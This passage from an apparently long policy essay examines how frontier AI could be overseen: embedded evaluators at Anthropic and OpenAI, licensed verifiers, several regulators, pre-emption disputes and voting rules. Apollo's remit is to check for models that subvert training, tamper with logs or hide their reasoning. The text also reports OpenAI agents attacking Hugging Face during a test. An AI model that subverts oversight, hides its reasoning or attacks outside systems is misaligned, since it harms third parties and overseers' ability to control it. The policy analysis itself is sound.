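Random assignment would remove the choice of evaluator, but it requires several qualified evaluators. In October, METR was the only one in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a proposal that could worsen the shortage. It would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, so that they can't carry secrets to a rival. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR could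 not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement with METR protects secrets with a milder restriction. The six people inside Anthropic may not share its information even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects.

Relying on METR at both companies means that any blind spot in its methods will probably affect both assessments. But people who have examined two developers can recognise when one is doing something unusual, and a ban on working for both would sacrifice that knowledge.

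### What the evaluators can see

At Anthropic, the six METR staff have company computers, office space and the internal tools that the company's own risk assessors use. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. However, Clubic reports that Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

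OpenAI's terms start from the other end. Each assessor gets what OpenAI thinks its particular assignment requires. Apollo, for instance, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

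Apollo will receive code, data and training results, and will be able to question intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. These limits matter most for the third claim. An engineer who once saw a model tamper with its own logs might not be on the list, and Apollo would have no reason to ask for someone it had never heard of. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety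 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had since dismissed, called that an "awkward overpromise" which the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the four assessors are credible, but he agrees that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

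OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the programme is small, since a first attempt can reasonably be small, but a weaker reply to the complaint about the promise, which contained no mention of a first phase. Anthropic had announced much broader access for METR a month earlier, so a lack of industry standards can't be the whole explanation.

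### What they may publish

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be free to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

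Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators in the lowest tier have much weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic refused, the public might never learn of an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

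OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can check. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, readers won't learn what the employee said, but Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

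Access to private documents has already changed what the public knows. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, where *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

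Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but a reader could have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was well short of doubling its pace, and testing the released model could not have corrected that impression. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. This is a better reason to have a second evaluator than a general wish for more opinions, because when secrecy prevents the public from checking an evaluator's work, only someone else with access to the same secrets can check it.

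### What overlapping remits would add

OpenAI's four assessors, like those in the test case, provide wide coverage but little of this cross-checking. Apollo and METR might notice some of each other's mistakes about monitoring, but under the announced terms nobody is assigned to repeat METR's search of the largest training run or Transluce's review of OpenAI's evaluations.

Assigning only one team to each area may be the right choice if teams are scarce. Suppose a team misses a serious fault in its area 30% of the time, and a second, equally good team makes errors that have a correlation of 0.4 with the first team's. If both examine the same area, they both miss the fault 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 17.4% of the time, so the chance of catching it rises from 70% to about 83%. Sending the second team to an unexamined area instead raises the chance of catching a fault there from zero to 70%. Keeping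 both teams in the first area finds more faults only if that area is more than about 5.6 times as likely to contain one.

But the sum assumes that assessors report what they find. If nobody else sees the evidence, an assessor hoping for a renewed contract might describe a serious fault as a minor one. Overlap between assessors discourages this as well as catching mistakes, because the first assessor knows that someone else may check the same records.

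The Gujarat case suggests a cheap way to get most of that benefit. After the four assessors had filed their reports, a lottery could pick one area for a second team to examine from scratch. This would add about a quarter to the cost instead of doubling it. On the figures above, it would raise the average chance of catching a fault only from 70% to 73%. Its main value would come from the other three areas, where the assessors would have worked knowing that their area might be picked.

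A second team would also burden the developer, whose engineers would have to explain the same systems twice. More outsiders would know the company's secrets. According to Reuters, the companies already worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The second team could reduce this risk by working only on the company's premises and computers, but its members would still remember what they had seen.

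### Licensed private verifiers

Contracts like these last only as long as both sides want them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a system that would not depend on a developer's goodwill. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they suggest that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services.

The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of accidents. Private regulators would devise methods of meeting them, and the government would license the regulators whose methods it found adequate. Each developer would choose a licensed regulator and follow its rules. A regulator could lose its licence if its clients missed the targets. Hadfield and Clark think this would suit AI because governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules, while private firms could hire experts and would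 profit from inventing better and cheaper methods.

The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of this idea, which it calls independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney took up in 2025, drew on the same idea. An early form of the bill would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

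Two other state measures take different approaches. AB 1405, a California bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, set standards for their conduct and given people a way to report misconduct, as drafted in 2025. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from 2028. All three measures seem to let developers choose their own auditors, which was the weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

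Critics of licensed verifiers fear that developers will choose the least demanding one. Legal protection could make this worse, because it is worth the same whichever verifier issues the certificate. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $40 million to a developer. A strict verifier would require safety work costing $30million, and a lax one would require work costing $5 million. The developer would gain $10 million with the strict verifier and $35 million with the lax one. Strict verifiers would lose their clients, then either relax their standards or close.

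Hadfield and Clark answer that the government supervises the verifiers and can withdraw their licences. Suppose that, in the example, a developer loses its protection if the government catches its verifier being lax. The strict verifier then becomes the better choice only if the government catches lax ones more than 62.5% of the time. At that rate, the lax certificate is worth an average of $15 million (0.375 × $40 million), or $10 million after paying for the safety work. Catching that many is possible, but it would be hard for an agency that turned to private verifiers because it lacked expertise.

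The government also can't judge verifiers by whether their clients cause disasters, because disasters are too rare. Suppose five developers use a lax verifier, which raises each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% a year. There is still about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the verifier's record will look perfect. Counting accidents works much better for common harms, such as self-driving car crashes. For rare harms, the government would have to test the verifiers directly, for instance by sending them models with planted faults. That takes some expertise, but much less than evaluating every frontier model.

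Assigning verifiers by lottery would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one, but it would also remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark count on to improve methods. Verifiers could instead compete for assignments, with the most going to those that found the most planted faults. This would require several verifiers, even if each developer had only one at a time, so that the state could compare them and drop the worst.

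## One regulator or many

A state that licenses several verifiers can compare them with one another, but it has nothing to compare itself with. Some scholars therefore also want regulatory diversity, which means that different rules or authorities apply to the same activity. For example, a bank with branches in London and New York answers to both British and American supervisors. Governance is polycentric if it has many centres of authority and none stands above all the others.

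An argument for varied rules may give no reason to have more regulators, because one agency can write different rules for different regions. Adding regulators also does not always produce different rules, since two agencies can enforce the same rulebook.

### Elinor Ostrom's case for many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did much of her early work on the police. Reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments around American cities into a few large ones, expecting the small ones to duplicate each other's work. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her 2009 Nobel lecture in economics, Ostrom said her team had studied 80 metropolitan areas and rarely found two departments providing the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more with the same resources than the most efficient ones in areas with few.

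These findings are evidence against the assumption that one large agency must be cheaper or better. The departments mostly served different people, however, so the findings do not support having two bodies check the same thing.

Ostrom is best known for studying shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, which local users often managed well under their own rules. She argued that no planner could work out the best rules in advance, because rules combine in too many ways. Twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether to close the fishery in spring, already give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rulebooks. If ten villages each try a different one, they can copy what works elsewhere, and a bad rulebook ruins only one fishery.

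This works if people can see the results and if failures stay local. AI regulation meets those conditions only in part. Two states with different incident-reporting schemes could learn within a year or two which brings in more useful reports. But catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison, and a model that one government wrongly allows can harm people everywhere. Ostrom saw similar problems in climate policy, where polluting activities can move to places with weaker rules and some governments leave the effort to others.

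### What the law of requisite variety requires

Ostrom also drew on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Designing Complexity to Govern Complexity* (1995), Ostrom used the law of requisite variety, from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), to argue that a few uniform rules cannot cope with very varied conditions.

Suppose an AI system can go wrong in 12 ways and a regulator has 3 responses. Ashby assumes that any given response leads to a different outcome for each fault. With 3 responses for 12 faults, the regulator must use at least one response for 4 or more faults. Those faults lead to at least 4 different outcomes, and at most one can be the outcome the regulator wants. In general, *d* faults and *r* responses leave at least *d*/*r* outcomes. To get the same good outcome every time, the regulator needs at least 12 responses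 and must be able to tell the 12 faults apart.

Like Spivack's *k*-role bound, the law sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't specify how many organisations must hold them. A single agency with 12 responses satisfies it, but 12 agencies that can only impose the same fine do not, because they have only one response among them.

Ostrom's argument from Ashby's law to many regulators needs the further premise that a central agency tends to apply one rule everywhere and knows too little about local conditions. Her fieldwork supports this premise for fisheries and irrigation. The premise is less convincing for training frontier models, since a handful of companies train them and sell the same model everywhere. It is more convincing for the use of AI, because a hospital and a bank can have quite different problems with the same model.

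### One mistake in every bank

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes a different case for variety in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014). She criticizes the Basel accords, in which bank supervisors from many countries agree on how much capital banks must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

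The accords require less capital for assets that supervisors consider safer. The first accord, in 1988, required banks to have $8 of capital for every $100 of ordinary business loans but only $4 for every $100 of home mortgages. Later rules lowered the requirement to $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage-backed securities with a top credit rating. With $8 of capital, a bank could then hold $100 of business loans or $500 of these securities, and a 1.6% loss on the securities would wipe out the capital.

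Banks in many countries responded to the same incentive by buying the same kind of asset, so they lost money together when American house prices fell. Romano argues against imposing one set of rules on the whole world because regulators know too little about which rules are right. When everyone makes the same mistake, nobody is in a position to notice it or make up for it, as with evaluators whose errors are correlated. She would let a country depart from Basel if an international review found that the departure did not endanger the wider financial system, and the reviewers would reassess it periodically.

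One reply is that banks will exploit the differences, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma found in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012) that banks tended to move money into countries with fewer regulations. Another is that bank failures in one country affect people in others. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008, more than 300,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands had money in its online accounts, and their own governments compensated them.

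Romano's reviewers are supposed to catch cases like Landsbanki. To do that, they would have to recognise a dangerous rule in advance, which she doubts regulators can do. Her argument is still a good reason to be wary of any worldwide rule that nobody can revise, but she needs reviewers who are better at spotting bad exceptions than at writing good rules.

Several lawmakers can also make the same mistake without agreeing to act together. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that a proposed AI law in Utah and a bill in Congress both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model trained with fewer operations turns out to be dangerous, neither would cover it.

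### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks with a state charter have two supervisors, the state's own agency and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. At many of these banks, the two take turns conducting the main examination, which happens every 12 or 18 months. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to find out how much a bank's rating depends on who examines it.

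The schedule is fixed, so a bank in trouble can't choose the more lenient examiner that year. Both examiners apply the same rules and use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. If a bank's ratings rise and fall with the rotation, the difference must come from the examiners.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal supervision, banks reported worse loans, held more capital and made lower profits.

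Leniency seems to have done harm. Where state examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the government aid they received during the financial crisis. This part of the evidence is weaker, because lenient examiners were not assigned to states by rota. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference in leniency mainly to the greater weight that state examiners gave to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

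The second examiner was useful even though both applied the same rules, because only the rotation made it possible to measure how lenient the state examiners were. A single federal agency might have been stricter still, since no bank would have had a lenient examiner every other time.

The banks could not choose between the two examiners, but they could sometimes switch to a different regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from another federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010. Taking a matter to whichever authority seems most likely to give a favourable answer is called forum shopping, and it can reduce a system of several regulators to a single weak one.

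### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers the clearest case of other regulators correcting a leading one. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both crashes, a single sensor gave a false reading, and software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and most of the world was used to following its lead. On 11 March 2019, the FAA told other authorities that the MAX was still airworthy. China grounded its MAX fleet the same day.

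| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United Kingdom | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation gives a regulator expertise it could not otherwise afford, but Boeing still paid these employees and decided their careers. A 2020 House committee report describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the delegated employees who replied reported potential undue pressure.

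A lack of information does not fully explain the delay. After the first crash, the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

The foreign regulators also had failings. The European agency and others had relied largely on the FAA's work when they approved the MAX, so their approvals added little to the original check. None of them grounded the fleet after the first crash. After the second, they grounded it on little more evidence than the similarity between the two. They could do this because each controlled its own airspace and needed nobody else's consent. When the FAA followed, it cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site, so foreign pressure may not have been the reason.

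By the time the 737 MAX returned to service, the other authorities had stopped relying on the FAA's assessment. The European agency carried out its own review and test flights, and let pilots switch off a false stall warning using a method the FAA did not allow.

A government that distrusts another country's AI regulator can do less to protect itself than one that distrusts another country's aviation regulator. It can bar a company from offering a model to its citizens, as it can close its airspace to an aircraft. But it cannot so easily stop people from running a model that anyone can download, or stop a model from doing harm while its developer is testing it abroad. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a release for a foreign regulator to block.

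### Should AI governance have a centre?

Other fields have long faced the choice between a single international body and several smaller ones. Aviation, for example, has no world regulator. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on that history in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* to set out six considerations for AI. They wrote the paper well before ChatGPT, just after an international AI panel proposed by Canada and France failed to win G7 approval.

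| Consideration | Favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | World Trade Organization (WTO) rules carry so much weight that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiply travel and reporting costs |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | A tariff deal among 19 countries took 8 months in 1947, and one among 125 parties later took 91 |
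| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them, but campaigners also won a landmine ban by changing forum |
| Coordination | Either | The treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate |

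Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture with either one body or several. A single body gives lobbyists one target, which may make capture cheaper, as in the example of buying consents. With several bodies, powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to every forum, while smaller parties cannot.

Cihon and colleagues do not weight the considerations they list, so the list does not settle whether one regulator is better than many. They conclude that design matters more than the number of bodies, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than having none. They suggest watching whether the existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

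Four years later, *Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, argued that rivalry between states made an ambitious new institution unrealistic. It recommended strengthening the existing bodies and the links between them. Scholars call such a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex.

Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, is now much more critical of what these institutions produce. He lists the declarations from the Bletchley summit in 2023 to the New Delhi summit in 2026, where 88 countries and international organisations adopted a non-binding text. In his view, each unenforced declaration makes the next one count for less, as printing money reduces the value of each note. He adds that a pretence of protection may leave people worse off than no protection, because it relieves the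 pressure for real rules.

Floridi does not object to all non-binding rules. Iterative soft law prepares the way for binding law, as decades of data protection guidelines did for Europe's privacy regulation. Substitutive soft law takes the place of binding law. He gives four signs that a text belongs to the iterative kind:

1. It has an expiry date or a review.
2. It sets a timetable for a binding successor.
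3. It gives specific duties to named parties.
4. It requires monitoring or reports.

By these signs, he counts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts as mostly substitutive.

The complaint is persuasive about declarations but less relevant to plural oversight. A single world body that issued an unenforceable statement every year would cause the same inflation, while three regulators that could each impose fines would not. Floridi's stronger point is that fragmentation benefits the companies and governments that want the fewest rules, and that they have the means and motive to prolong it.

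### The American dispute over state laws

In the United States, the debate over one regulator or many has become a dispute about pre-emption, the power of federal law to override conflicting state law. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and several states have written their own. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

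President Trump tried another approach in December 2025. His executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which it says is hardest on start-ups. It also says that some states force ideological bias into models and regulate beyond their borders.

A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It denied some federal broadband funds to states with laws that the administration considers onerous. It also told agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Each state legally remains a separate centre of authority, but a state that needs the grants may agree not to enforce its own AI laws.

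The administration also lobbied states directly. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator. The bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate.

Other states were less easily deterred. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

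The industry's case for a single rulebook is strongest where state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in a debate on 1 December that some laws require a website to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI.

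Schruers also worries about small businesses, which can't afford lawyers in 50 states. That is a fair objection to broad AI laws, but a weak one to laws on frontier models. The heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill, for instance, fell on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, called the states "laboratories of democracy". So far, they have produced ideas faster than results. Colorado passed the first general state AI law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. Nobody will find out how well the first version would have worked. Colorado's experience did show other states which provisions would meet the most resistance, but not which ones would improve safety.

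#### A ceiling or a floor

Congress could pre-empt state laws with a federal ceiling, which stops states from going further than the national rules, or a federal floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the freeze.

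Their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children.

Even this version would have left more than one overseer. The federal government would write a single rulebook for companies, but state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A state could therefore act on a violation that a federal official ignored.

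On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the ceiling with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). States could keep laws that protect people better than the federal act does. Somebody would have to decide which laws qualify, and the answer may not be obvious. One state might require an audit every six months by a firm the developer chooses, while the federal act requires one a year by a licensed verifier. The state law is stricter about timing, but given the evidence from Gujarat, it would be rash to call it more protective.

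A floor would also leave companies with much of the patchwork they complain of. A developer that sells one model nationwide usually has to build it for the strictest state, so one lax state does little damage as long as the developer wants customers elsewhere, but one state with a foolish rule can impose it on the whole country. That danger to the public is the reverse of the one Bostrom described, in which the most lenient government decides what everyone is exposed to.

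At the start of December, the bill had not passed and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November's elections and take over in January, which makes a ceiling less likely, but Trump can still veto a floor.

#### California's case against OpenAI

California has meanwhile sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for Congress, and its suit does not depend on any AI statute. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.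 He also invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The penalties might be trivial for OpenAI, but Bonta also wants substantial court orders that would make the company monitor its models properly, test them in secure environments and give up any profits from the practices he objects to. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users.

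The July version of the FRONTIER Act preserves general laws, so it would probably have allowed suits like this one. A state that may not write rules for AI developers could therefore still act as an additional overseer through its courts. Lawsuits can also uncover evidence that evaluators cannot get, because a party can ask a judge to compel testimony from employees whom Apollo may not question.

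Courts are poorly suited to setting technical standards, though. If nine states win nine different orders about how OpenAI should monitor its agents, the company could face contradictory instructions from judges who know little about AI. A judge can also rule only on the case before the court, so an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google, even if their tests had the same weaknesses.

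### The division of powers in the European Union

The European Union already has a single rulebook, the AI Act of 2024, and the dispute there is over who enforces it. Under the act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most systems built with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants.

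Many products fall on both sides of the boundary. If a French company builds a hiring tool on an American model, the French authority oversees the tool and the AI Office oversees the model. When the tool rejects women unfairly, the fault may lie in the model or in what the company built on it. A national authority that can't get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The two bodies therefore divide the subject matter, like the four assessors, and mostly don't check each other's work.

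In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Office alone should supervise any system whose maker also built the underlying model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It argued that this would concentrate scarce expertise and spare companies from dealing with many authorities. Its case was stronger because many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing their national authorities.

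The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026. It strengthens the AI Office's role over systems built by the makers of their underlying models, but the member states secured exceptions for areas such as policing, border control, the courts and banking. It also postpones the act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). National authorities will therefore have less to enforce until then, while the Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

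European privacy law shows the benefits and drawbacks of centralisation. A company deals mainly with the privacy authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for many American technology firms is Ireland. Critics have long accused Ireland of being too lenient with these firms. But other countries' authorities can object to a draft decision, and a joint board settles the disagreement. In 2021 Ireland planned to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine was €225 million.

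Putting general-purpose models under the AI Office gives companies no reason to pick a lenient home country, because there is only one supervisor. It also removes the fellow regulators who could object to a lenient draft decision. The act replaces them with weaker checks. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office formal warnings about dangerous models, and a board of national representatives can advise it. Companies can challenge their fines before the Court of Justice, but national authorities that think a fine is too low have no equivalent of the procedure that raised WhatsApp's.

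## How several bodies reach one decision

When European privacy authorities disagree about a fine, their joint board can settle on a figure between the extremes. Deciding whether to release an AI model leaves less room for compromise. If only two of three bodies would allow the release, the decision rule determines whether the developer may go ahead.

### Three rules for the same panel

In a hypothetical case, three bodies each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

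| Decision rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the three may block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| The majority decides | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Suppose three bodies review each model independently, and each catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If any one body can block a release, a dangerous model gets out only when all three miss it (0.2³ = 0.8%), but a safe model gets out only when all three clear it (0.9³ = 72.9%). If all three must agree to block, they stop only 51.2% of dangerous models (0.8³). A government that adds two regulators to its first and requires unanimity to block a release therefore raises the share of dangerous models that get out from 20% to 48.8%.

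Adding bodies can matter less than changing how they vote. Five such bodies voting by majority would release 5.8% of dangerous models, which is better than three bodies voting by majority but far worse than three that each have a veto.

The best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. If ten of every 100 models are dangerous, vetoes prevent about one more dangerous release than majority voting does, but block about 22 more safe models. Vetoes are worth it only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 23 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That is probably true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not of one that gives poor advice about pensions.

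Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms, which sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) showed that how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their errors combine. In theory, an organisation with enough decision-makers could avoid both errors almost entirely, as long as each does better than chance. But *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) notes that the corresponding theorem in engineering relies on an infinite number of components, which would cost an infinite amount. Errors that the decision-makers share would also make this result harder to achieve.

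### Landau, Heimann and the space shuttle

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended the duplication and overlap that reformers wanted to remove from government. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), he claimed that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". For example, if each office independently fails 10% of the time, each added office cuts the chance that they all fail by 90%. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) also quotes him as saying that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors.

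Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on the neglect of this principle, claiming that NASA had "virtually guaranteed" the disaster when it made efficiency its standard. That is a strong claim to base on one accident. Their general point is easier to accept, and they illustrate it with the Boeing 747, which carries three inertial navigation systems but needs only one to fly.

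Spare navigation systems protect against only one kind of failure, having no working system. Managers deciding whether to launch a shuttle can make two kinds of error, launching an unsafe one or holding back a safe one. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) therefore extended Landau's theory to cover both errors, which statisticians call type I and type II, and used it to study NASA before and after the accident.

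Applying Landau's arithmetic to launch decisions can make them less safe. If any one of three offices can order a launch, as any one of three navigation systems can guide an aircraft, NASA will rarely miss a safe launch but will fly more often when it shouldn't. If all three must approve, it will launch fewer unsafe shuttles but delay more safe ones. Both arrangements are redundant, so a proposal for redundant oversight is incomplete unless it specifies which bodies can block which decisions.

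The rule also has to cover cases where a body is unsure. Before Challenger's last flight, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. If the managers had required data showing that the flight was safe, the same lack of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground. A panel of AI overseers will often include a body that can't tell whether a model is dangerous, and the outcome may depend on whether its abstention counts as consent.

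### Consistent bodies and an inconsistent majority

Now imagine a law that blocks a model if, and only if, it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Three regulators vote as follows:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator B | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

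Each regulator has applied the law correctly to its own findings. Yet a majority finds the model dangerous, a majority finds its safeguards inadequate, and a majority votes to allow it.

Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it goes well beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

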